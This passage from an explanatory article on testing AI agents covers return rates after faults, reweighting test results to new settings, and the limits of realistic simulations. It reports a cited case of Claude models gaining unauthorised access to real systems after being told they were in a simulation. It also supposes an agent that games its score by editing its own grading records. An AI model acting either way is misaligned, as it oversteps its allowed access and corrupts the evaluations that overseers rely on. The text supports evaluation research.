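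An agent can also wrongly believe it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after testers told them, incorrectly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may try routes it would otherwise avoid, so an obvious simulation could make its return rate too high as well as too low.

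### From test tasks to other settings

Engineers can often estimate an agent's return rate in a new setting by adjusting for the mix of faults there. Suppose an agent returns after 90% of timeouts and 30% of removed tools. In a test with equal numbers of each, its return rate is 60%. At an airline where 95% of faults are timeouts and the rest are removed tools, it should be about 87%, if the rate for each type of fault stays the same.

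That condition can fail because a new interface may change how often agents see evidence of a problem, as it did in the flight test by He and colleagues. Rajcic and Søgaard favour observing agents in realistic simulations over scoring their goals, but they admit that people's uses of agents keep changing, so a simulation that is realistic now may not stay realistic.

An agent that wants a high score and one that wants the customer on the right flight may behave identically in every test, but differently at an airline where the agent can edit the records used to grade it. Reweighting the test results can't reveal this difference in goals, because the agent couldn't edit those records in any of the test runs.
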